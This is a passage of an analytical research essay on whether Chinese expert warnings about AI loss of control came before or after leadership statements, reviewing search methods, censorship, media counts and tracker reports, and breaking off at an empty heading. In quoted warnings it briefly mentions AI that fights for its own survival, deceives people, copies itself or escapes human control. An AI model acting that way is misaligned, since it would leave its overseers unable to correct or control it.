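People are bad at thinking up search terms. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts asked 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates, to list words that would find Twitter posts about Obamacare, the American health-insurance law. Together they listed 149 words, and 66% of the words were each listed by only one person. In a similar exercise on the Boston Marathon bombing, the retrieved posts looked strongly negative or fairly positive on average, depending on which list was used.

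Censorship gives Chinese writers another reason to vary their words. After the artist Ai Weiwei was arrested, censors blocked his name on many sites, and users began to write the Chinese word for "love" instead, which sounds like his surname. King and his co-authors use this case to show how people who follow a fixed list of keywords can lose track of a conversation that is still going on.

Even without censorship, warnings about AI can be indirect. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the computer scientist Fang Bingxing, who wrote in 2020 about AI that harms humans to defend its "right to survive". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned in 2023 that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. Neither quotation, at least in English, mentions losing control. A 2024 technical standard includes a warning about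 models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but the quoted passage does not mention losing control either.

Searching only for 失控 ("loss of control") could make expert discussion appear to follow leadership statements when it preceded them. If experts wrote for years about intelligence explosions and self-replicating machines, then switched to 失控 once Xi had used it, the search would show a jump after his speech even though only their vocabulary had changed.

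Wasil and Durgin found search terms by starting from 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) and reading the results, which led them to other terms such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They did not aim to be systematic. King and his co-authors offer a more formal method. The researcher begins with a set of relevant documents and trains several classifiers, programs that learn to tell these documents from a larger pool. Documents in the pool that a classifier mistakes for the relevant ones are likely to concern the same subject in different words. The computer ranks the words that distinguish them, and a person picks out the useful ones, because people are much better at recognising good search terms than at recalling them. The researcher then has to search the whole period with the finished list, or each new term will create its own apparent start date.

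### Missing and duplicated articles

Some Chinese articles disappear before anyone counts them. Tortoise Media's *Silenced in China* (2020) reports that some are gone within minutes of publication. Whole accounts can disappear too. Lingua Sinica's *Silencing University Voices* reports that between 600 and 700 articles vanished overnight when Beijing Normal University deleted a student publication's account.

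Deletion most affects the answer to who came first if it removes early warnings about AI but leaves later ones. If half of the relevant articles from 2021 were deleted but other AI articles survived, the share for 2021 would be half its true value, and discussion would seem to begin later than it did. If closing an account removes AI articles of all kinds, the share may hardly change, even though the raw count falls.

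The best figures on WeChat suggest that deletion alone is unlikely to explain a large rise. WeChatscope collected 1.04 million articles in 2018, and roughly 11,000 of them, about 1%, later disappeared. In 8,092 cases, WeChat's notice attributed the deletion to the publisher. Wang and Fan's list of the year's ten most sensitive topics includes gene-edited babies but not AI. However, these figures come from news accounts and are eight years old, and deletion could have been much heavier than average on one subject.

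Wang and Fan's method cannot detect articles that WeChat's filters block before publication. *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (Ng 2015), which followed more than 36,000 WeChat posts, found evidence of such filters for terms like "June 4", the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Neither study shows that 失控 ("loss of control") was ever blocked. If it had been, and officials had lifted the block after a speech by Xi, the count would have jumped even if people had been trying to publish such articles all along. Authors and editors also cut passages themselves, for instance from translated Western essays, and the published article doesn't show that anything was removed.

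Search engines also lose articles and get dates wrong. In a May 2024 essay, the blogger He Jiayan described searching Baidu, China's main search engine, for pages about the entrepreneur Jack Ma from 1998 to 2005. He got one result, which was actually from 2021. Google and Bing did only slightly better. WeChat removed the essay within a day, but the China Media Project translated it. One misdated page would barely affect a large weekly count, but it could ruin a search for the first mention. Every candidate for the earliest text therefore needs a second source for its date, such as a print edition or a saved copy.

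A document may have more than one correct date. The Tsinghua glossary gives its publication date as 28 December 2025, but Tsinghua CISS lists it on its English website under 20 January 2026. Both dates fall before Xi's speech of 30 January, but they are more than three weeks apart, so the same rule for choosing a date has to apply to every text.

Reposts have the opposite effect from deletions. Xinhua and *People's Daily* often republish each other, and Lingua Sinica describes how commercial portals repost Party media because they are not allowed to employ their own reporters. One Xinhua report on a speech can become hundreds of articles within a day. These copies appear just after a leader speaks, which makes discussion look more like a response to the leadership than it may be. They can also create a false sequence. Wang notes that Xinhua reported on a foreign-policy conference on 28 December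 2023 and that *People's Daily* ran the same account the next day. In a daily series, the newspaper would appear to follow the news agency, although both carried the same official text.

The remedy is to group near-identical articles, date each group by its earliest copy, and record the number of copies separately. The grouped count is better for working out who said something new, and the number of copies for measuring how widely a message spread.

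Live collection can fill some of the other gaps. WeChatscope's program saves each article, revisits the page and restores the saved copy if the original is gone. WeChatscope's *API Documentation* shows that each record of a removed article includes its publication date, removal date and WeChat's stated reason, so a researcher can count the article in the week it first appeared. The program cannot recover anything that disappeared before its first visit, or before the project began in January 2018.

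Saved copies can also disappear. Beijing police detained the founders of Terminus 2049, a volunteer archive of censored articles. Lingua Sinica's *In the Firing Line* reports that FreeWeChat, an archive of deleted posts, lost its web host after a complaint from WeChat's owner, Tencent. Researchers who depend on either kind of archive should keep their own copies.

### Word lists, coders and language models

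A word list is quick to apply, and anyone with the same archive can repeat the count, but the count can include articles where 失控 refers to a delivery van rather than an AI system. Trained coders can tell the difference, but they are slow and disagree with one another. Two people should therefore code part of the sample separately and report how often they agree. Where possible, they should not see the date or the author, because a coder who knows that an article appeared the day after Xi's speech may read more into it.

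Language models now make it practical to classify every article instead of a sample. Both RiskNet and *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of company annual reports, first use keywords to find texts about AI and then have a language model classify them. *The AI Risk Observatory* matches "AI" only in capitals, because otherwise "Shanghai" would count. The model never classifies articles that the keywords miss, so the keyword list should cover a broad range of AI terms and leave out words for risk.

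The model can also record how substantive each text's discussion is. Of the 643 annual reports from 2025 that mentioned AI risk, *The AI Risk Observatory* rated only 10.4% as substantive. A similar scale for Chinese texts would help distinguish a provincial official who repeats "always under human control" in a list of slogans from a scientist who spends three pages on how control could fail.

If the researcher switches to a newer language model partway through the series, the count may jump at the switch even if the discussion has not changed. The researcher should therefore classify the entire period with one version of the model and one set of instructions, and use the hand-coded samples to test the model separately on early and late articles and on Party and commercial media.

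People also need to check who is speaking. Li Qiang (李强), who wrote the Tsinghua entry on loss of control, is an associate professor of law whose name has the same characters as the premier's. A program that matched names would record his definition as a leadership statement. A byline can also name someone who did not write the article. Lingua Sinica reports that *People's Daily* once published a commentary under the name of the basketball player LeBron James, whose representatives said he had only given interviews. If the paper published a warning about AI under a foreign scientist's name, a coder would need to confirm that the scientist wrote it.

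## What counts of People's Daily and WeChat show

Several research teams have counted or classified Chinese articles about AI, but there appears to be no published count of articles on AI loss of control for 2023 to 2026, when leaders began to speak of human control. Chinese academic databases may hold one that English-language papers don't mention. The existing counts mostly measure something broader, such as tone, "ethics" or "risk", and most stop too early. They still give a rough idea of how people wrote about AI before the leadership took up the subject.

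### Good news on both platforms, 2015–2018

Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, compared about 140,000 AI articles that People's Daily Online and WeChat accounts published between 2015 and 2018. Coverage on the two platforms was surprisingly similar, although the researchers had expected WeChat writers to challenge the official narrative about AI. Companies and government bodies dominated both, the main subject was AI's economic promise, and the tone was strongly positive, with little critical debate.

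The team used topic modelling, in which a program groups words that tend to appear together. The researchers then named the groups and combined related ones into broader frames, one of which was "socio-ethical". They found no prevalent topic in that frame on People's Daily Online, which is good evidence that the ethics of AI was not a regular subject on the Party newspaper's website before 2019.

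It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because topic models tend to absorb small subjects into larger ones. The team tried models with up to 80 topics. If an 80-topic model covered the whole collection, the average topic would represent 1,750 articles, and forty articles about runaway machines would probably be absorbed into a topic on robots. The measure of tone has a similar weakness. It divides the number of positive words by one more than the number of negative words, so an article with twenty positive words and four negative ones scores 4. An article in which a scientist praised China's progress for two pages and then spent a paragraph on how machines might escape control would still be scored as positive.

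The only leadership statement in this period came at Xi's Politburo session in October 2018, two months before the period ends. The study therefore provides a baseline for later counts, but no before-and-after comparison.

### Early worries on WeChat and Zhihu

Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, found much more concern by searching more narrowly, for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" on WeChat and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with technology workers and students. Their results date from November 2014 to December 2020. After discarding duplicates, advertisements and plain news reports, they read and coded 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts.

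On WeChat, 27.1% of these articles stressed the risks of AI and 7.1% the benefits. On Zhihu, the figures were 38.7% and 19.4%. These results are consistent with the positive picture in the larger study, because people who write about "AI ethics" are more likely to be worried than people who write about AI in general.

The category closest to loss of control is "concerns for humanity", which made up 10.3% of the concerns on WeChat and 9.1% on Zhihu. It includes fears that AI will surpass people and threaten the human race, but also that it will make people lonelier or take the human touch out of nursing and teaching. Some Zhihu users' fears of a self-conscious AI that manipulates people were counted separately, under human autonomy. The true share for loss of control could therefore be above or below 10%.

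Mao and Shi-Kupfer report that fears of AI overtaking humanity were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018, and so before the Politburo's first study session on AI. If first mention is the test, ordinary internet users preceded the leadership. But these users were anonymous and often took their examples from science fiction such as *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, so it seems unlikely that they influenced the Politburo.

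Their data also show how easily a shared phrase can be mistaken for evidence of influence. In a 2018 keynote that appeared on WeChat, Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked whether the "double-edged sword" of AI was an angel or a devil. Xi used the same metaphor on 8 July 2026. A program that searched leaders' speeches for experts' earlier wording would match the two, but Mao and Shi-Kupfer describe the metaphor as a typical argument on WeChat, so Xi could have picked it up almost anywhere.

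Unusually, they also recorded who wrote the articles. Researchers wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles, while government-affiliated bodies and Party media wrote 6.1%. Tracking these shares over time would show whether the range of speakers widened after a leadership statement, but the figures combine all six years. Splitting them up would not help much, since 395 articles is only about five a month. About two thirds of the WeChat articles cited American or European sources, so foreign influence is a serious possibility even in this early material.

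Some of the difference between WeChat and Zhihu may come from how the two researchers coded the items. They checked their agreement on twenty items from each platform and then seem to have coded one platform each.

A smaller study examined 23 of the most influential investigative reports about AI on WeChat from 2019 to 2023, and one of the researchers summarises it in Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*. The reports were sceptical or hostile. Their main complaints were that machine logic was intruding on human activities such as dating, that apps turned everyday behaviour into data, and that algorithms were taking away people's agency at work. The best-known report, from People Magazine, described food-delivery riders who risked their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm.

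Although those riders had lost control of their time, the companies still controlled the software, and two of the companies promised to adjust their apps after the report spread. A coder who counted the report as discussion of AI loss of control would be misclassifying a labour dispute.

The team chose the 23 reports for their influence, so the reports cannot form a time series. They do show that Chinese journalists could criticise AI companies years before Xi's initiative of October 2023. According to Sixth Tone, Chinese media seldom follow regulatory moves closely until officials have made a decision. If so, journalists may precede the state on working conditions but follow it on regulation, and a finding about one kind of AI risk may not apply to another.

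### A turn towards risk after ChatGPT

Among studies of Party media, *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics* (Zhu and Zhong, 2024) comes closest to covering the right years. It examines 16,343 People's Daily Online articles on AI from March 2021 to February 2024 and compares two periods. Up to November 2022, the articles were mostly positive and about AI's development and uses. From December 2022, immediately after ChatGPT's release, they gradually turned to reflecting on and criticising AI's potential risks.

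The comparison does not show that ChatGPT caused the change, or that Party media moved before Xi's initiative, because the second period includes the Politburo's reference to risks in April 2023, Xi's initiative in October and Li Qiang's Davos speech in January 2024. Suppose that the website published the same number of AI articles every month. If coverage followed ChatGPT, and articles about risk made up 4.7% of the total every month from December 2022 onwards, the average for the period would be 4.7%. The average would be the same if coverage followed Xi, and the share stayed at 2% until September 2023 and then jumped to 10% when he announced his initiative.

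"Potential risks" is also a broad label, which could cover fake videos and job losses as well as AI loss of control. Zhu and Zhong treat the coverage as a measure of government attention, so their result provides little evidence about independent discussion.

Their collection averages about 450 articles a month, enough for a monthly series. Researchers could code each article for whether it discusses loss of control and see whether the rise in such discussion began in early 2023 or that autumn, which is a better question than the one they asked.

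### The Policy Change Index

Chan and Zhong's Policy Change Index measures how far *People's Daily* has departed from its usual choice of front-page articles. Their data cover 1,910,989 articles from May 1946 to March 2019, of which 11.8% ran on the front page.

For each quarter, they train a model on articles from the previous five years. The model uses an article's text and details such as its length and whether it appeared at a weekend to predict whether it ran on the front page. They use 60% of these articles to train the model, 20% to choose its settings and 20% to test it. They then apply the model to articles from the quarter after those five years and compare its performance there with its performance on the test.

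They measure performance with a standard score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall here refer to the articles that the model picks for the front page. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a model that never picked the front page would be right about 88% of the time and would have learned nothing. The index for quarter *s* is then:

PCI(*s*) = |F1(*T*ₛ) − F1(*s*)|

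*T*ₛ is the five-year window before the quarter. If the model scores 0.80 on the test and 0.60 on the new quarter, the index is 0.20.

A fall in the score suggests that editors have begun to put unexpected subjects on the front page. That happened in early 2004, when articles on rural support and social safety nets moved up. But the index uses an absolute value, so a sudden improvement in the score raises it as much as a fall of the same size. Before 1993, reformers and conservatives were pressing the paper to promote different priorities, and the model did poorly. It did much better in the first quarter of 1993, which Chan and Zhong took to mean that the reformers' priorities had won. They found largely the same pattern of spikes with two-year and ten-year windows.

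They say the index signalled four policy changes months ahead: the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the economic reforms of 1978, the faster reforms of 1993 and the slowdown under Hu Jintao. The spike in early 1993 came at least seven months before the reform programme of that November. The one in early 2004 came about eighteen months before October 2005, the date they give for Hu's slowdown.

These leads depend on which dates are used, as with Xi's statements on AI. According to Chan and Zhong's chronology, the Party endorsed the slogan of the 1993 reforms in October 1992, and Hu first used his slogan in September 2004. The index followed the first slogan by two or three months and led the second by about six.

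The index also missed some large events. It gave no advance sign of the Cultural Revolution, which Mao began covertly, or of the 2008 stimulus package, which was a response to the global financial crisis. It did not register the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown at all. The 2008 failure is the most relevant here. If Chinese leaders took up loss of control in response to sudden advances in foreign AI, the index would probably have missed that change for the same reason.

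It is hard to tell how much of the index's record reflects predictive skill. The chronology has thirteen events, and one came before the index begins. Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms, but they compare the spikes with the events by eye, with no fixed threshold for a spike. The model's numerical representation of Chinese words was also built from all of the newspaper's text up to 2017, so later language influenced its predictions about the 1960s. Chan and Zhong acknowledge this and explain that using only earlier text would have made the representation worse.

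A spike does not show which policy is about to change. To find out, Chan and Zhong sampled articles that the model had placed correctly and incorrectly, 75 of each for the years before 1993, and sorted them into topics by their own judgement. They argue that an observer at the time could have done the same. That may be true, but they sorted the articles already knowing what happened later.

The larger problem for AI is that the index responds to broad shifts in the newspaper, not to single issues. Suppose a quarter has 500 front-page articles and the model also picks 500, 350 of them correctly. Its F1 score is 0.70, close to its usual test level during Xi's rule up to 2019. If editors then added five front-page articles on AI loss of control and the model missed all five, the score would fall to about 0.697, a change too small to notice on a chart. A quarterly index also could not separate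 Xi's two speeches of July 2026.

Part of the method could still be useful. For each topic, Chan and Zhong take the articles that the model predicted would run further back and calculate the share that ran on the front page. One could calculate the same share for articles on AI risk alone. If it rose in the weeks before Xi's Shanghai keynote, that would be some evidence for the groundwork explanation. The calculation would require a new copy of the newspaper's archive, because the code is public but Chan and Zhong cannot release the *People's Daily* data.

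The more recent *Indexing China's Regime Politicization* (2025) extends further but is even coarser. It uses two million *People's Daily* articles to measure how politicised the regime was from 1949 to 2023. It gives only one value a year, so it cannot separate the aftermath of ChatGPT's release from Xi's initiative in October 2023.

### When the numbers move for other reasons

A simple count of headlines can mislead as badly as a complicated index. Xi's name appeared in close to 600 *People's Daily* headlines in 2025, 21% fewer than before, according to Lingua Sinica, which attributes the drop to fewer foreign trips. The paper reports each meeting at a summit separately, so one missed summit can remove half a dozen headlines. Some foreign observers had already taken an apparent decline that summer as a sign that Xi was losing power. But no other leader gained the headlines he lost, and he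 still had more than three times as many as Li Qiang.

The political calendar also produces shorter swings. China Media Project's *Summer Break, Power Intact* (2025) shows that fewer headlines name Xi each August, when the top leaders spend about two weeks at the seaside resort of Beidaihe. After the 2025 break he went to Tibet, and nine of the ten front-page articles on 21 and 22 August carried his name in a headline or large subheading. Someone who compared those two days with the previous week would find an enormous rise that reflected only Xi's return from holiday.

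Counts of AI articles are open to the same mistake. On 17 August 2026 *People's Daily* ran two matching front-page columns on AI, a design the China Media Project describes as unusual. One was about AI's benefits for people in China, and the other was about China's help for poorer countries. A passage from Xi's Shanghai speech ran across the top of the second column.

These columns came a month after the speech, so a researcher who looked for responses only within two weeks would miss them. They also contain the word *anquan* (安全), "safe", but in a promise that the Party will keep AI safe for everyone. A researcher who counted safety words would therefore record reassurance as concern. Comparing August coverage with coverage from the same weeks in earlier years would remove some of the effect of the time of year, but it would not help with an event like the Shanghai conference, because the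 speech and the extra coverage come at the same time every July.

### The missing series

The newest counts of Chinese social media concern subjects other than loss of control. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics on Weibo, a microblogging platform, from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutional accounts promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed eight emotions and made particular use of satire. Another Weibo study, *AI冲击何以引发职业焦虑?* ("Why does the impact of AI cause job anxiety?"), covers November 2022 to December 2024 but is about unemployment. Hung (2025) applied topic modelling to official and semi-official texts on AI and internet governance. His article, accepted in November 2024, cannot cover the following two years.

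International studies don't fill the gap either. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted AI risks in the news of six countries, not including China. The same team's *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 27 countries and has a category for existential risks, but it uses only English-language articles. For China, these would include at most what the media publish for foreigners.

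The table compares the main counts with the dates of the leadership statements.

| Count | Period | Nearest measure to loss of control | Leadership statements within the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 2015–2018 | Socio-ethical frame | October 2018 |
| Mao and Shi-Kupfer | November 2014–December 2020 | "Concerns for humanity" | October 2018 |
| Chan and Zhong | 1951–March 2019 | None | October 2018 |
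| 23 investigative reports (Sixth Tone) | 2019–2023 | Reduced human agency | April and October 2023 |
| Zhu and Zhong | March 2021–February 2024 | "Potential risks" | April and October 2023, January 2024 |
| Zhang | August 2023–January 2025 | AI ethics | October 2023, January and July 2024, perhaps January 2025 |

None of these counts extends to the Politburo's second AI session in April 2025, let alone the four statements of 2026. They also can't be combined into a longer series, because the researchers used different categories, and a shift from "concerns for humanity" to "potential risks" would reflect a change of researchers.

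What is missing is a pair of weekly series, one for the print edition of *People's Daily* and one for a fixed list of WeChat accounts. Both should run from January 2018, ten months before Xi's first Politburo session on AI, to at least the end of 2026. For each article, the researcher would record:

- the date of first publication and, for the newspaper, the page
- the author's role, with government advisers as a separate group
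- how directly the article speaks of loss of control, on the same scale as the leadership statements
- whether it quotes or paraphrases a leader
- whether it refers to a foreign event or text

The fourth item would probably be the most informative. If articles on loss of control doubled after 17 July 2026 and nearly all the additional ones quoted Xi, the increase would be mostly repetition. If many of them described technical failures and never mentioned him, the increase would look more like part of a debate that his speech had made easier or that was growing anyway.

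The amount of work is manageable. At Zhu and Zhong's rate of 450 a month, People's Daily Online would have about 49,000 AI articles over nine years, and the print edition would presumably have fewer. Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 31,252 articles after checking it against 300 they had labelled by hand.

Getting the articles will probably be harder than classifying them. Allaham and colleagues started with 178,172 links and could download only 17.5% of the articles, mostly because of paywalls and dead pages.

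## What the trackers show about who spoke first

Outsiders have no count of Chinese articles on loss of control, so they depend mainly on trackers, the people and organisations that regularly collect and date Chinese statements on AI safety for foreign readers. Trackers pick out notable texts and explain who wrote them, but they rarely measure how common such texts are. They are therefore a better guide to when loss of control was first mentioned than to how much discussion of it grew.

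### Four trackers

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, publishes a newsletter on policy documents, technical papers and expert statements, usually with a paragraph on what each item implies. It also publishes a longer report about once a year. The second of these reports, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), has 107 slides and draws on Concordia's own database of research papers. It discloses that Concordia hosts forums, advises on policy and has taken consulting fees from companies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that at the Shanghai conference of July 2025 Concordia ran a safety forum and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists that future AI systems may escape human control. Concordia is close enough to the debate to hear about new documents early, but it also benefits if the debate looks lively.

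Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment write longer analyses at irregular intervals, using Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents to reconstruct the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Interviews can reveal what happened before a document appeared, which newspaper archives can't, but people who lobbied for an institute will probably remember their lobbying as important whether or not it was.

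Wasil and Durgin's 2024 comparison of American and Chinese statements was a one-off. They looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so even an influential Chinese professor who dismissed the danger could not appear in their results. They preferred statements by officials and by academics who advise officials, and did not try to describe the debate over how likely the risks are.

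*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, is even more selective. It collects statements chosen to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. It also gets the founding date of CnAISDA wrong, giving June 2025, while Singer and colleagues date the launch to February. The memo cites their paper, which was published in June, so MIRI may have mistaken the paper's date for the association's. The memo then places a warning by the computer scientist Andrew Yao "not long after" the founding, but the warning came about four months after the February launch.

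### The early texts

Sheehan's chronology begins around 2020, and its first landmark is the 2021 paper by Gao Wen and his co-authors. They described how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. They called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. The paper is a sustained treatment of loss of control by almost any standard, and it came two years before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

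It was not the first, though. Fang Binxing warned in 2020 about AI that fights for its own survival, and Singer and colleagues trace concern among a small group of Chinese scientists to the late 2010s. People keep finding earlier examples as they search harder. "Late 2010s" is too vague to show whether these scientists were worried before the Politburo's first AI session in October 2018. The one dated Chinese text that Singer and colleagues cite from those years is a 2019 set of principles, led by the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, under which AI should be safe and controllable. Those are two of the three adjectives Xi had used the year before.

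Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, referred to AI safety in public talks from around 2020. According to Sheehan, he did so more often and more urgently in 2023, though Sheehan gives no count of the talks. By the Shanghai conference of July 2024, Yao was comparing AI to a new and far more powerful species, and he said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Gao, whose early warning came three years before, described AGI at the same conference as a distant possibility, and so had apparently not become more alarmed, at least about the timing.

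### How "always under human control" travelled

The phrase "always under human control" is the best evidence that experts influenced the leadership. It appears almost word for word in both the 2021 norms and Xi's initiative. The table lists other uses that Concordia and MIRI recorded.

| Date | Speaker or text | Wording in English |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee | AI is always under human control |
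| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the United Nations | Risks beyond human control must not occur |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | AI always remains under human control |
| November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science | AI must remain under human control |
| March 2024 | Wang Yi, foreign minister | Human control is part of AI safety |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | AI should always be controlled by humanity |
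| September 2025 | Ma Zhaoxu, vice foreign minister | AI kept under human control at all times |
| July 2026 | Xi's Shanghai keynote | The phrase of October 2023 again |

Sheehan's account goes straight from 2021 to October 2023, which leaves out the ambassador's speech. As MIRI quotes him, Zhang told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Ambassadors do not improvise their government's position at the Security Council, so some version of the idea had probably won official approval at least three months before Xi announced it. Counting from the speech shortens the experts' lead over the state from 25 months to 22. The speech also suggests that the foreign ministry handled the idea before Xi's announcement.

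The 2021 text was a government document, but Sheehan calls it soft law from a single ministry and cautions that it did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. Xue Lan chaired the committee, and its members include Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has since warned the Security Council about extinction. No tracker identifies who drafted the sentence, so the trackers don't show whether the phrase began with scientists or with the ministry.

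A few shared words are also weak evidence of borrowing. Anyone who wants people to stay in charge of machines might write "always under human control", and the phrase is broad enough to cover a customer's right to switch off a chatbot. Diplomats use similar language about weapons. *AI Safety in China #24*, from Concordia AI, describes a November 2025 government white paper that calls for weapon systems to be kept under human control. An older text on weapons could be the source of both the norms and the initiative. Stronger evidence of borrowing would be a longer run of identical words, a draft that links the two documents, or a person who worked on both. Borrowing still seems more likely than coincidence, because the initiative was a short statement of principles on the same subject as the norms, and its drafters would naturally have consulted existing Chinese texts.

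The direction is easier to establish from October 2023 onward. Ministers and diplomats repeated the phrase, and in September 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 states in the introduction that it formulated the framework to implement Xi's initiative, so we don't have to infer influence from similar wording.

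The introduction gives the initiative, which was eleven months old by then, as the reason for the framework. The Third Plenum was closer in date and may have sped up the work, but it was not the stated reason.

### More papers and a new audience

The only proper time series from a tracker counts research papers. For April 2023 to May 2024, Concordia AI collected papers with substantial Chinese authorship on the safety of the most advanced AI. These averaged six a month in the first seven months and nearly fifteen a month in the next six.

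Those two periods divide around the start of November 2023, about two weeks after Xi's initiative, but the jump between them doesn't establish that researchers were responding to it. Concordia compared the average for the months since its previous report with the average for the months before, which cannot show whether the count rose suddenly in November or steadily all year. Papers also take months to write, so researchers must have begun many of the winter's papers before Xi spoke.

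The count may not measure worry well either. Concordia left out research on smaller models, so a laboratory that moved its existing safety work to large ones would raise the total. The number of all Chinese papers on large models was presumably rising too, but there is no figure for it. The collection also includes work on watermarking and detecting fake videos, which has little to do with losing control of AI. The count does establish that a sizeable group of Chinese researchers worked on the subject when, in Concordia's judgement, top leaders had no apparent focus on it.

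Concordia seems to have held leaders to a stricter standard than researchers. The same report mentions that Premier Li Qiang and Wang Yi had both spoken of human control, but it did not count Li's remark as focus, even though it counted a paper on watermarking as safety work. One can defend the difference because making a remark takes little effort, but a comparison of who came first needs one standard for both groups.

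Gao Wen's later articles are more informative than the paper count. In November and December 2023, one to two months after Xi's initiative, he wrote for two newspapers, one under the Central Party School and the other under the Party's propaganda department, and mentioned the risk that AGI could lead to human extinction. He had made much the same argument to scientists in 2021. Gao's first mention came two years before Xi's, but his access to Party readers may well have depended on Xi having spoken.

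Others addressed official audiences at around the same time. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, told delegates to China's top political advisory body about the risk of losing control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry, mentioned catastrophic loss of control in a November 2023 paper. After the Third Plenum in July 2024, a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote in *People's Daily* that China should study "frontier safety technology" and keep large general-purpose models controllable. The range of speakers widened after leadership statements, as the licence explanation predicts. But these are only a handful of texts, and Concordia and Carnegie found them because they were looking for statements about loss of control.

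### A lecturer, a framework and a low ranking

In a keynote at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former university president, argued that once AI takes charge of its own training, it could exceed what people can predict and control. He had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier. According to Concordia AI, he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced systems.

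Zheng may have told the Politburo the same thing in April and repeated it afterward, or he may have learned in April that the subject was welcome. Gao's lecture to the Politburo also came before his paper. The trackers have found no public warning from either man before his lecture, so neither case fits a story in which a scientist warns the public and the leaders then invite him to tell them more. Only one slide of Zheng's talk covered the danger.

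TC260's framework had reached version 2.0 by 15 September 2025. The government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). China Daily reported that it added a principle on preventing loss of control. In a commentary on the internet regulator's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. In the Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also saw the new version as evidence of growing concern over loss of control, and found that it treated catastrophic risks in more depth than version 1.0.

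The new principle appeared four and a half months before Xi used the term "loss of control" at a closed session and ten months before he used it in Shanghai. If only the explicit term counts, the technical committee TC260 preceded Xi. But it may still have been following instructions, because it was revising a framework it had written to carry out his initiative, and he had called for monitoring and emergency response five months earlier.

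Other official work from the same months points the other way:

- The final versions of China's first national standards on AI security kept to current harms and left out emerging risks from frontier systems, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.
- One week after framework 2.0, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no reference to loss of control in them.
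- In November, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, China's main event on internet governance, published a report on loss of control and other risks to human survival. The official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.
- That same month CAICT ranked loss of control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority.

According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT based the ranking on its view that the harm would be very severe, but was unlikely in the near term and depended on immature technology. CAICT recommended long-term monitoring. The report could fairly count as one more acknowledgement of the risk, but as a guide to what the state plans to work on, it is evidence of limited interest.

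Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also casts doubt on the experts' influence. It reports that academics were still debating AI governance intensely in 2025, but that many of their discussions seemed to have little effect on policy and that the regulator had become more cautious about binding rules.

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark, a set of tests for AI models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the new version added loss of control, deception and self-awareness. CAICT's published results in 2025 had narrowed to factual errors and the security of coding models, so the additions changed the stated scope of its testing. But the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new version, and it was unclear when CAICT would test for loss of control.

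The benchmark's date is hard to interpret because CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, lectured at the January study session where Xi spoke about loss of control, and Xi's remarks were not published until June. The benchmark was announced 111 days before the remarks were published, but eleven days after the speech, which Yu presumably heard. Eleven days is too short to design the institute's largest revision of its tests, so most of the work must have been done before the speech. Yu could still have decided afterwards what to emphasise in the announcement.

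It is also unclear whether legal scholars were following Xi. In the spring of 2026, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an outline for a model AI law that would require developers to prevent catastrophes arising from "technical loss of control". In English, this is very close to Xi's unpublished phrase. The scholars may have heard his phrase, but they could have written theirs without it, because one of the group's leaders, Zhou Hui, had already argued in late 2025 that the government should have the power to suspend AI that threatens human existence.

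### After Xi's Shanghai speech

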